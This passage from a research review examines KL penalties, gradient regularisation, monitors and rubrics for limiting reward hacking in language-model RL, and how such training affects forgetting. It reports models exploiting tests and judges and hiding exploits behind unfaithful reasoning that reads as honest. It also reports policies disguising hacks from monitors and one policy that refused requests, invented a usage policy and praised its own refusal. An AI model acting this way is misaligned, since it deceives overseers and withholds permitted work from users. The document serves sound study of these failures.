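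Surprisingly, the penalty made the models' written reasoning less likely to match their responses. In their June follow-up, Golechha and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model three times with β = 0.02 and three times without a penalty. The model learned to hack in both cases, but with the penalty it more often wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then submitted an exploit. The team calls this mismatch unfaithful reasoning. A Qwen model's reasoning was often unfaithful without the penalty and almost always unfaithful with it.

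The KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. An exploit can be a single line of code, but openly planning it may change hundreds of tokens from what the reference model would have written. Suppose the reference model reasons normally and then cheats in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and openly plans to cheat and then does so in 1 of every 10,000. Both kinds of response pass and earn the same reward, so the closed-form optimum keeps their ratio at 10 to 1. About 91% of the exploits therefore follow reasoning that doesn't mention them.

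The KL penalty can hide evidence of an exploit without stopping it, which matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch cheating. Applying the KL penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Deducting half a point whenever a model judge found the reasoning unfaithful made it faithful, though a successful hack still earned 4 points. Golechha and colleagues warn that rewarding faithfulness directly could have side effects. The models with faithful reasoning also scored worse on tests for broader misbehaviour, so the models that are easier to monitor may be more harmful.

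The team describes the work as preliminary. All the problems shared three simple exploits, which a model can use without much thought. An exploit that takes several steps to plan would be harder to leave out of the reasoning.

### Prompts, monitors and repairs

Telling a model not to cheat helps a little. Adding such an instruction lowered the hacking rate in *BAITBENCH* by 6.2 percentage points, and instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating in Roth and colleagues' games but didn't end it. Training can overcome such instructions. Golechha and colleagues tried six endings to the prompt at β = 0.02, ranging from a ban on exploits to a request for them. The model learned to hack with all six, latest when it was told not to and earliest when it was told to.

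Some developers tell the model during training that exploits are allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. This is meant to stop a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving in other situations. Golechha and colleagues couldn't clearly reproduce Anthropic's results with this method, and on two of their tests they saw the most misbehaviour under these prompts.

Monitors can do better, but they often fail when used in training. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at recognising clear hacks by already trained coding agents, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. When Wong and colleagues deducted points during training for hacks that a model judge detected, most runs still ended in hacking. The policy had learned to make its exploits look innocent, and the share of exploits followed by a block of explanation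 rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it. A monitor that read the model's internal activations also failed in most runs.

Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern, which also explains Hou's result. A monitor also doesn't need to catch every hack if honest attempts earn more reward on average. With a 90%-accurate monitor and a model that solved about 35% of the problems, they estimate that a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

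Adding easier problems reduced hacking in their experiments, which fits the fact that honest attempts receive less reward on harder problems. In some of their other experiments, better monitors returned hacking to its level before training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports similar success in coding and medical environments, where the best methods achieved performance comparable to training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

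Repairing the tests removes the reward for exploiting them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately lets the model rewrite its tests and studies ways to stop the hacking by intervening in the model's internal representations, but it says that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. A developer who knows of such a loophole has little reason to rely on a KL penalty, because at the values tested the exploit still added more reward than the penalty subtracted.

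Developers can only repair the loopholes they find, though, and Deng and colleagues expect finding them to get harder as training tasks become more complex. They instead try to predict in which training runs the model will start hacking early. They used a simulator fitted to smaller runs to choose a new order for the same problems, and the model then trained for 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant. The new order delayed the hacking but did not remove the loophole from the tests.

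## Experiments that vary the penalty and the kind of reward

The sweeps in the previous section varied β under one kind of reward. A test of whether learned rewards need a stronger KL penalty than rule-based rewards would train the same model on the same problems while varying both the reward and the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Michael Noukhovitch and two colleagues, comes closest to such a test.

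They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, the school maths problems Hou also used, first with a rule that checks the final answer and then with a model judge. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was given the problem and the correct solution, and scored the correctness of the policy's response from 1 to 5. They also trained models with a reward model on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The maths rows show accuracy on test questions, and the AlpacaFarm rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The last column shows a rival method, explained below.

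| Reward | Parameters (billions) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, GSM8K | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, GSM8K | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge, GSM8K | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge, GSM8K | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
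| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 1.5 | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 3 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely lowered the larger model's. When the judge provided the reward, the larger model ended far worse than it started unless it was trained with a penalty. The smaller model learned to get undeserved reward from the judge by writing many brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. With the reward model, the penalty helped at all three sizes.

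Supporters of a penalty for learned rewards would expect this pattern, but the judge result depends heavily on one comparison. The smaller model's results are averages of three runs. With the judge, the standard deviations were 3.8 points without a penalty and 1.7 with one, so the gap of 3.5 points could be chance. The larger model's gap of 54 points is too big to dismiss, but the paper gives no spread for that model, and whether a run collapses may depend on its random seed.

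### The untuned penalty on maths

According to their appendix, Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for the maths problems. They used 0.05, a conservative value from their RLHF experiments. The drop from 52.1% to 44.2% is therefore the effect of one particular penalty, and a weaker one might have caused a smaller drop. They also put the penalty in the loss and estimated it with k3, the TRL library's default for GRPO. The gradient of k3 differs from that of the intended objective.

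The closed-form optimum doesn't explain the drop. A correct answer earned 2 points, which at β = 0.05 multiplies its odds by e⁴⁰, so the penalty should hardly affect a fully trained policy. The smaller model probably learned more slowly. The same calculation makes the judge result less reassuring. One extra point from the judge multiplies an exploit's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the penalty may have delayed the collapse without removing the incentive for it.

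The AlpacaFarm comparison is fairer to the KL penalty. The team tried five values of β for each of the two smaller models and two for the largest, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty did no more for true reward than stopping an unpenalised run early. In AlpacaFarm, the unpenalised runs finished 4 to 9 points behind the penalised ones even with early stopping, so the penalty seems to have had a benefit that early stopping didn't.

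The size of that benefit is uncertain. The team repeated the whole process, including the initial training and the reward model, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a KL penalty, the three win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a spread larger than the differences between methods.

### Penalising steep rewards

The alternative method, gradient regularisation, is meant to keep the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response changes its score a lot. It doesn't limit how far the policy moves.

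Suppose two responses give the same solution, but one has some extra brackets. Their true quality is almost equal, so if the judge scores one of them much higher, at least one of the scores is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound for reward models. Call two responses close if they are within a distance δ of each other, and assume that the true rewards of close responses differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy are close but have proxy scores more than K apart. If K is greater than Lδ, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss (its average error in predicting preferences) exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

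2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Take K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5. For such a pair, the proxy gives one response at least a 95% chance of being preferred, when the true chance is at most 62%. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022 nats.

Nobody can measure these pairs during training without knowing the true reward. But a policy on a sharp peak also loses a lot of reward when its weights change slightly, and developers can measure that. Write J(w) for the average proxy reward at weights w. The method maximises

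J(w) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(w)‖²

where ∇J is the gradient, ‖∇J‖ is its length, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of this objective involves second derivatives, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. The software instead computes the ordinary gradient, shifts the weights very slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two.

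Suppose there is a single weight, and the slope is 1 at its current value and 1.01 after a step of 0.001 uphill. The slope is rising at a rate of 10, so with γ = 0.01 the update shrinks from 1 to 0.9. If the slope had fallen to 0.99, the update would have grown to 1.1. The method therefore makes smaller updates where the slope steepens uphill and larger ones where it levels off.

It needs no reference model and adds little computation. In one maths experiment, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

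Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every row of the table. It also beat the KL penalty in all three AlpacaFarm repeats, although a KL penalty with reference resets did best with the most accurate reward model. The maths comparison gave gradient regularisation an advantage, however. The team tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for the runs with no penalty, and the higher rate helped gradient regularisation. They ran the KL penalty only at the lower rate, with one untuned β.

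The theory also does not carry over directly to language models. It assumes that responses vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. In maths, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward can also change sharply between similar responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the method could favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. The run_tests() exploit from the previous section may be an example, since almost any program that replaces the test function passes.

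### What no penalty can guarantee

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove more generally that a correction computed only from what is recorded during training cannot guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts two responses, one correct and one an exploit. The training record would be the same if their roles were reversed, so the correction would make the same change in both cases. If it made the exploit less likely in one case, it would make the correct response less likely in the other. This limit applies to both KL penalties and gradient penalties because neither uses any other information about correctness.

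In their simulations with eight prompts, gradient regularisation didn't stop the probability of exploits from rising. They point out that this doesn't contradict the earlier results, which show improvements on particular tasks but don't guarantee them on every task.

If the reference model rarely uses the exploit, a KL budget does give a weaker guarantee by limiting how often the trained policy can use it. For example, if the reference model uses the exploit in 0.1% of responses, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can do so in at most about 4%, and a policy within 1 nat in at most about 22%. But learning to solve a problem every time, when the reference model solves it once in a thousand tries, takes 6.9 nats, so budgets this tight would also prevent much of the learning.

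Moya and colleagues instead suggest auditing some of the accepted responses and training against the exploits found. In their test, a half-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised correctness to 95.2%. The audits gave true labels, which are easy to get for digit sequences but much harder to get for long programs.

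### Why a smaller β didn't match reference resets

The calculation for R1-Zero showed that, in theory, training for k periods at penalty strength β and resetting the reference model after each period leads to the same optimum as one long run at β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice. They used a reward model to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model to label the preference data and judge the final summaries.

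| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The percentages are win rates against the dataset's own summaries. For the smallest Pythia model, the team compared keeping the reference fixed at β = 0.06 with resetting it every 200 steps at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the true reward was much higher with resets. No constant β did as well as resets. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

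The theory of sharp peaks offers an explanation. After each reset, the proxy reward climbed quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The next reset then held the policy near this better region. A smaller β lets the policy reach the same proxy reward but doesn't hold it there. On this account, a developer should keep training for a while after the reward has stopped rising, and longer periods did give better results. (ProRL's developers had introduced resets for another reason, to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward.)

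Resets did not have this advantage on general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.1% with resets and the largest model scored 49.2%, both slightly below their scores with an ordinary KL penalty.

### Points for format and easy questions

The rule-based reward in the GSM8K experiment was the sum of several rules. It gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 points for following the format, so a perfectly formatted response with a wrong answer could receive 60% of the maximum.

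Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on the format points. With gradient regularisation, it followed the format slightly less well but answered more questions correctly. Ackermann and colleagues see the focus on format as a form of reward hacking, even though neither reward is exploitable on its own. A developer could also make the format points worth less.

They found a second imbalance when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a rule-based reward on MATH, a harder set of problems. Overall accuracy was 54.8% without regularisation and 57.6% with the gradient penalty. The table groups the test questions by how well the model did on each type before training.

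| Accuracy before training | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Gradient penalty, step 250 | Gradient penalty, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

After step 250, the unregularised model improved only on the easiest questions. The team also calls this reward hacking, but "uneven learning" seems a better description, because a correct answer to an easy question isn't an exploit. The losses are only one or two points. The team didn't run MATH with a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show whether one would have helped.

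### Sweeps under a single kind of reward

A small KL penalty also made little difference in other maths experiments with rule-based rewards. *AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Accuracy was highest at β = 0 on all five benchmarks, where it was 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than at β = 0.001. The chance of finding a correct answer in 256 attempts hardly changed. But at β = 0, performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps, so the best setting for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

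In *iGRPO* (2026), the best setting was β = 0.0001, but the differences were small, and the final recipe uses β = 0 because it is simpler. These sweeps support dropping a β of 0.001 in maths, but they cover only very weak penalties, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a β of 0.05.

A stronger penalty can do harm when the rule has loopholes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model to multiply single digits with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training without a strong penalty, the share was 2.5% if each wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 prompts, and 16% if the same wrong answer passed on all of them. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on some prompts, the model learns to avoid it on others too, because it uses the same weights for every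 prompt.

Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 brought the share of exploits back to its level before training, but cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's behaviour, so it can also preserve an exploit that training without the penalty would have made rarer.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a more familiar trade-off with a learned reward when it varied β for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but also limited what it could discover. The paper's method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached the highest true reward at a moderate KL divergence. Like gradient regularisation, this method restricts the direction of policy changes more than their size.

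### Model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the KL penalty with judges on a much larger scale than Ackermann's team did. They treated scores from GPT-OSS-120B, a strong open model, as the true reward. The model scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to predict those scores. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

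When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked them. Most policies reached nearly the maximum score from the judge used in training, while their scores from the larger model fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. With a 14-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter policy, the team tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and saw similar hacking at every value.

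This is the strongest evidence against reading the GSM8K result as a general rule for judges, but the two experiments differ in many ways. Maths has a definite answer, which Ackermann's judge could see, while most of these prompts were open-ended. The reward scales also differed. On a scale of 0 to 9, with the strongest penalty tested (β = 0.1), an exploit that scores 2 points above an honest answer has its odds multiplied by the same e²⁰. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the factor even larger when the scores in a group are close together. A much stronger penalty might have worked, but we can't tell from this sweep what would have been lost in exchange.

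An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to fool both that judge and the larger model, whose scores kept rising too. The team discovered this by reading the policy's responses, which refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then praised the refusal. The trick also worked on a different benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. A high score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that a policy is good, and many of the experiments described here take their "true reward" from such a judge or from a larger reward model.

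### Written rubrics

Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A response that meets three of four equally weighted criteria earns 0.75. The judge is a neural network, even though the criteria look like a set of rules.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

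score = true reward + bias + noise

and treats reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. The bias might favour long answers, flattery or responses that declare themselves correct. As with Hou's damaged checkers, a policy can learn to exploit the bias but not the noise.

Rubrics don't remove that bias. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the larger model, the judge agreed with that model slightly more, but policies trained on its scores still hacked the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found a growing gap between the training score and an independent measure of quality. To counter this, it proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training, so that one template can't reliably satisfy the whole list.

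The experiments with a KL penalty on rubric rewards are discouraging:

- *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models to write research plans, and got better results without the penalty after a certain amount of training. With it, scores on some criteria, such as giving a detailed and specific solution, got worse as training went on.
- *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used rubrics to score behaviour in simulations that contained loopholes. A KL penalty changed the course of training only marginally.

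The first result is based on rubric scores, so it could partly reflect better exploitation of the rubrics. A KL penalty could still help here, but the two findings give a developer little reason to depend on one.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) goes further and argues from the closed-form optimum that no β above zero can remove a shortcut. It studies models that answer questions from source passages and can earn reward by copying sentences. The paper used β = 0.04 and argues that a larger value would only shrink the gain in reward along with the shortcut. It is right that no positive β removes the shortcut entirely, because the optimum always favours whatever scores higher. But its claim about larger values is too strong as a general one, since raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 in the earlier example of an overrated exploit replaced nearly all the exploits with honest successes. Whether such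 a useful middle range exists depends on how common honest successes are in the reference model and how far the judge overrates the exploit.

### Preference rewards and rules in the same run

Developers of general assistants often use several kinds of reward in one run. DeepSeek did this in the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, after the training for readable reasoning described earlier. It used rules to score answers to maths, coding and logic problems, and reward models to score the helpfulness or safety of responses to general requests.

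DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It had another model judge each pair four times, with the order randomised, and dropped pairs whose scores differed only slightly. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers.

The policy in *DeepSeek-R1* found ways to exploit the helpfulness reward model. The paper shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls, because the reward model wasn't scoring that skill. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because the policy could exploit those too, and because retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the process.

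DeepSeek's solution for general requests was to limit how long the policy trained on them. It included the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. It kept most of the settings from the first stage, which had the same weak penalty and resets as R1-Zero. A penalty that weak could hardly have stopped the policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward model, and the report does not mention raising it.

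Limiting the number of steps that use the learned reward works much like early stopping, except that training on the rule-based rewards can run for longer. It has the same weakness, which is that someone has to notice when the learned reward stops being useful. DeepSeek could see the problem in its Codeforces scores, but a decline in tact or honesty might not have shown up in any benchmark. The report doesn't compare different lengths or values of β, so we can't tell whether a stronger penalty on the general prompts alone would have allowed longer training. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer to that approach by varying the strength of the penalty by domain, but its report doesn't give the comparison either.

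## Whether models trained by reinforcement learning lose other skills

A model uses the same weights to solve equations, follow instructions, recall facts and refuse harmful requests. Training it on maths can therefore damage its other skills, even if the reward for maths has no loopholes. Researchers call this forgetting. A KL penalty might limit forgetting, but even without one, reinforcement learning causes much less of it than training the model to imitate written answers.

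Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, some by imitation and others by GRPO with β = 0. They then tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The best GRPO versions improved on the new task with almost no change on the benchmarks. Versions trained by imitation reached similar accuracy only when they lost old skills, most sharply after maths training. The trade-off under imitation was the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

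In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with larger models and other tasks. They trained the imitation models on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used β = 0.05 in the GRPO runs. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, which included competition maths and two safety tests. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

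| Model and trained task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
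| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In general conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training and stayed between 41% and 43% after GRPO. After the model was trained to imitate answers to the number puzzles, the rate was 0.0%. It may still have its knowledge but now treat every request as a puzzle. To look for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the original model, where 1 means no change, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation.

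### Why the model's own samples matter

A task usually has many good answers, some much closer than others to what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can only change how often the model gives answers it already writes, while imitation trains it to give whatever answers the dataset contains, including ones it would almost never have written.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting with a toy task. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the team measured forgetting by its accuracy on that task. GRPO rewarded any correct digit, while one of the imitation runs used 0 as the label for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

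The table shows invented probabilities for one picture of an even digit. Both trained networks are right 99% of the time.

| Network | Probability of 0 | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL(π‖ref) | KL(ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 16% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the original proportions | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Almost always answers 0 | 98.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.72 | 3.11 |

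Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like the second row, and imitating the arbitrary labels produces the third. When the team instead chose labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point, imitation caused even less forgetting than GRPO. Imitating the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also worked as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on the distribution that training leads to.

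Unlike imitation, GRPO also lowers the probability of failed responses. To test whether this was why GRPO caused less forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on only its own successes in the chemistry task. It forgot about as little as with GRPO. A method that used both good and bad examples from other sources behaved like imitation.

They also prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty ends at the always-passing policy with the smallest KL(π‖ref). The proof splits each update into two steps. The first discards the failing responses, which is the smallest change that makes every response pass, and the second fits the model to the rest. The proof requires a nearly exact fit in each round, but real software takes one small step and then samples again. In the table model from the section on weak penalties, these small steps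 let common answers crowd out rare ones. Training without a penalty can therefore leave a model fairly close to its starting point and still make its answers less varied.

Chen and colleagues warn, based on a simulation, that reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. The simulation represented old skills and the new task as two separate peaks of a distribution. When the new task was closer, reinforcement learning moved the model's second peak onto it and left the first almost unchanged, while imitation also took probability away from the first. The distant case may be more relevant to long reasoning runs from a base model, since all the runs in the table started from models that already followed instructions.

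### How well drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence in the toy task and found that it followed a single curve, whichever method they used. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Lambert quotes this figure in his lecture on language models, but R² for the language models was 0.71. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the toy task.

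This result uses the forward divergence, KL(ref‖π), which grows when the policy stops writing what it used to write. The reverse divergence, which the penalty uses, did nearly as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93, so this difference alone isn't a strong argument against the usual penalty. It also isn't a reason to put k3 in the loss. Doing so follows the forward direction on average, but it did worse than putting k1 in the reward on Shah and colleagues' biology test.

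Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on prompts from the new task. Developers usually compute the penalty on training prompts too, which an earlier section described as a weakness. But if divergence on those prompts predicts damage to other skills, the penalty could protect skills that the prompts never use.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL(ref‖π) and loss on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. Some runs don't fit the pattern at all.

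| Model | Training | KL(ref‖π) | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Imitating its own earlier answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B | GRPO, general knowledge | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | GRPO, number puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 1B | Imitating its own earlier answers, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B | Imitating a larger model, general knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 |

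A GRPO run with a KL divergence of 70.6 lost no points, while an imitation run with a divergence of 3.0 lost 14. KL divergence may still be useful for ranking runs of one model on one task, but a developer can't assume that a KL budget that was safe in one project will be safe in another.

### What changes when β changes

If reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples, removing the KL penalty should make little difference. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating their GRPO runs with β = 0 instead of 0.05. The balance between gains and losses was similar for every combination of model and task except Llama trained on instruction following, which also lost the most on other skills under GRPO in their main results. This is good evidence that the penalty isn't the main reason these runs forget so little. However, the runs lasted only two passes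 over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, and a model could drift much further in thousands of steps of reasoning training.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) trains models to handle harmful requests safely, using the model's confidence in its own response as the reward. A weak KL penalty caused the models to lose other skills.

| β | Safety score | Effect on general skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Down 5.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 3.7 on HumanEval |
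| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best general scores: 71.6 on BBH and 61.3 on HumanEval |

Since β made the difference, drift contributed to these losses, though the reward probably determined their form. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to patterns of refusal, and a confident refusal can earn a high reward whether or not refusing is right. A reward for correct answers doesn't create this incentive, so the result is better evidence for using a KL penalty with confidence-based rewards than for using one in maths training.

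A strong penalty can also leave the newly trained skill fragile. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied β during safety training and then fine-tuned the models on something else. The models trained with a smaller β had moved further from the reference model and were safer after the later fine-tuning. This comparison covers only values of β that preserved helpfulness and kept the variety of responses roughly constant, so it doesn't support removing the penalty. But it does mean that developers planning several stages of training have to consider how well each stage's results will survive the next.

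### Facts, refusals and instructions

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested the widest range of behaviour outside the training task. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or code, then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness, flattery, bias and instruction following. GRPO with β = 0.005 changed the scores by an average of 1.5 points, up or down, compared with 5.0 for imitation.

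Elcock and colleagues counted a behaviour as unchanged only if a statistical test placed the change within 5 points. By this standard, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour were unchanged after GRPO, 3 had changed, and 10 were uncertain. After imitation, 32 were unchanged and 18 had changed. The averages combine the maths and coding runs, so a rise in one could cancel a fall in the other and hide both effects.

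All three clear changes under GRPO were in Llama 3.1 8B. It became better at resisting jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also became more willing to answer factual questions, and its hallucination rate rose sharply. A pass-or-fail reward could encourage hallucination, because "I don't know" scores zero while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average. The habit of guessing could then spread from maths to factual questions. Elcock and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the other three models showed no comparable change. They also didn't measure calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), although a model that starts guessing probably becomes less well calibrated.

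These runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, with one seed each. They show that a short run with a weak penalty usually doesn't change these behaviours, but not whether the penalty was necessary, because no GRPO run used another β. Longer training may do more damage. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that open reasoning models have become worse at perceiving images and staying faithful to their sources, and warns that models forget basic skills after prolonged training without regularisation. Released models also differ in their training data, so something other than a missing penalty could have caused those losses.

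The effect of the data is easier to see when β stays the same. Cheng, Dai and Sun (*Euston*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to recognise false mathematical statements. They used GRPO with β = 0.001, first on a smaller set of synthetic statements and later on a larger one.

| Model | Accuracy at judging statements | AIME 2026 | Median response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
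| Before training | 29.5% | 69.2% | 19,217 |
| Smaller training set | 56.8% | 40.0% | 24,556 |
| Larger training set | 63.8% | 65.0% | 18,296 |

The first run lost 29 points on AIME and the second lost 4, which could be chance. A weak penalty therefore didn't determine how much problem-solving ability the model lost. Cheng and colleagues think the training data did, but they describe the first run as a baseline, not a controlled test. The longer responses may explain part of the loss, because an answer counts as wrong if the model hasn't finished after 32,768 tokens.

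That rule also makes the second run look better than it was. The original model failed to finish 26% of its attempts, and the trained model 8%. Among finished attempts, the original was right 90% of the time and the trained model 71%. This gap is partly because the trained model finished harder problems, but Cheng and colleagues conclude that its answers did get somewhat worse.

### Solutions the model stops finding

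Reinforcement learning can also erase skills within the task it trains. A model that solves a question in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training reduces the 5% to 0.5%, accuracy on that question falls by only 4.5 points, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts falls to 27%. The model may then stop sampling correct answers to the question, which leaves GRPO with none to reinforce.

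Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured how much of this loss is permanent. For each test question, they subtracted the model's accuracy at the end of training from its best accuracy at any point in training. On competition maths with β = 0, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 28.2 points when each question was scored at its best accuracy, but it had lost 17.5 of those points by the end. The average score shows only the net gain of 10.7 points.

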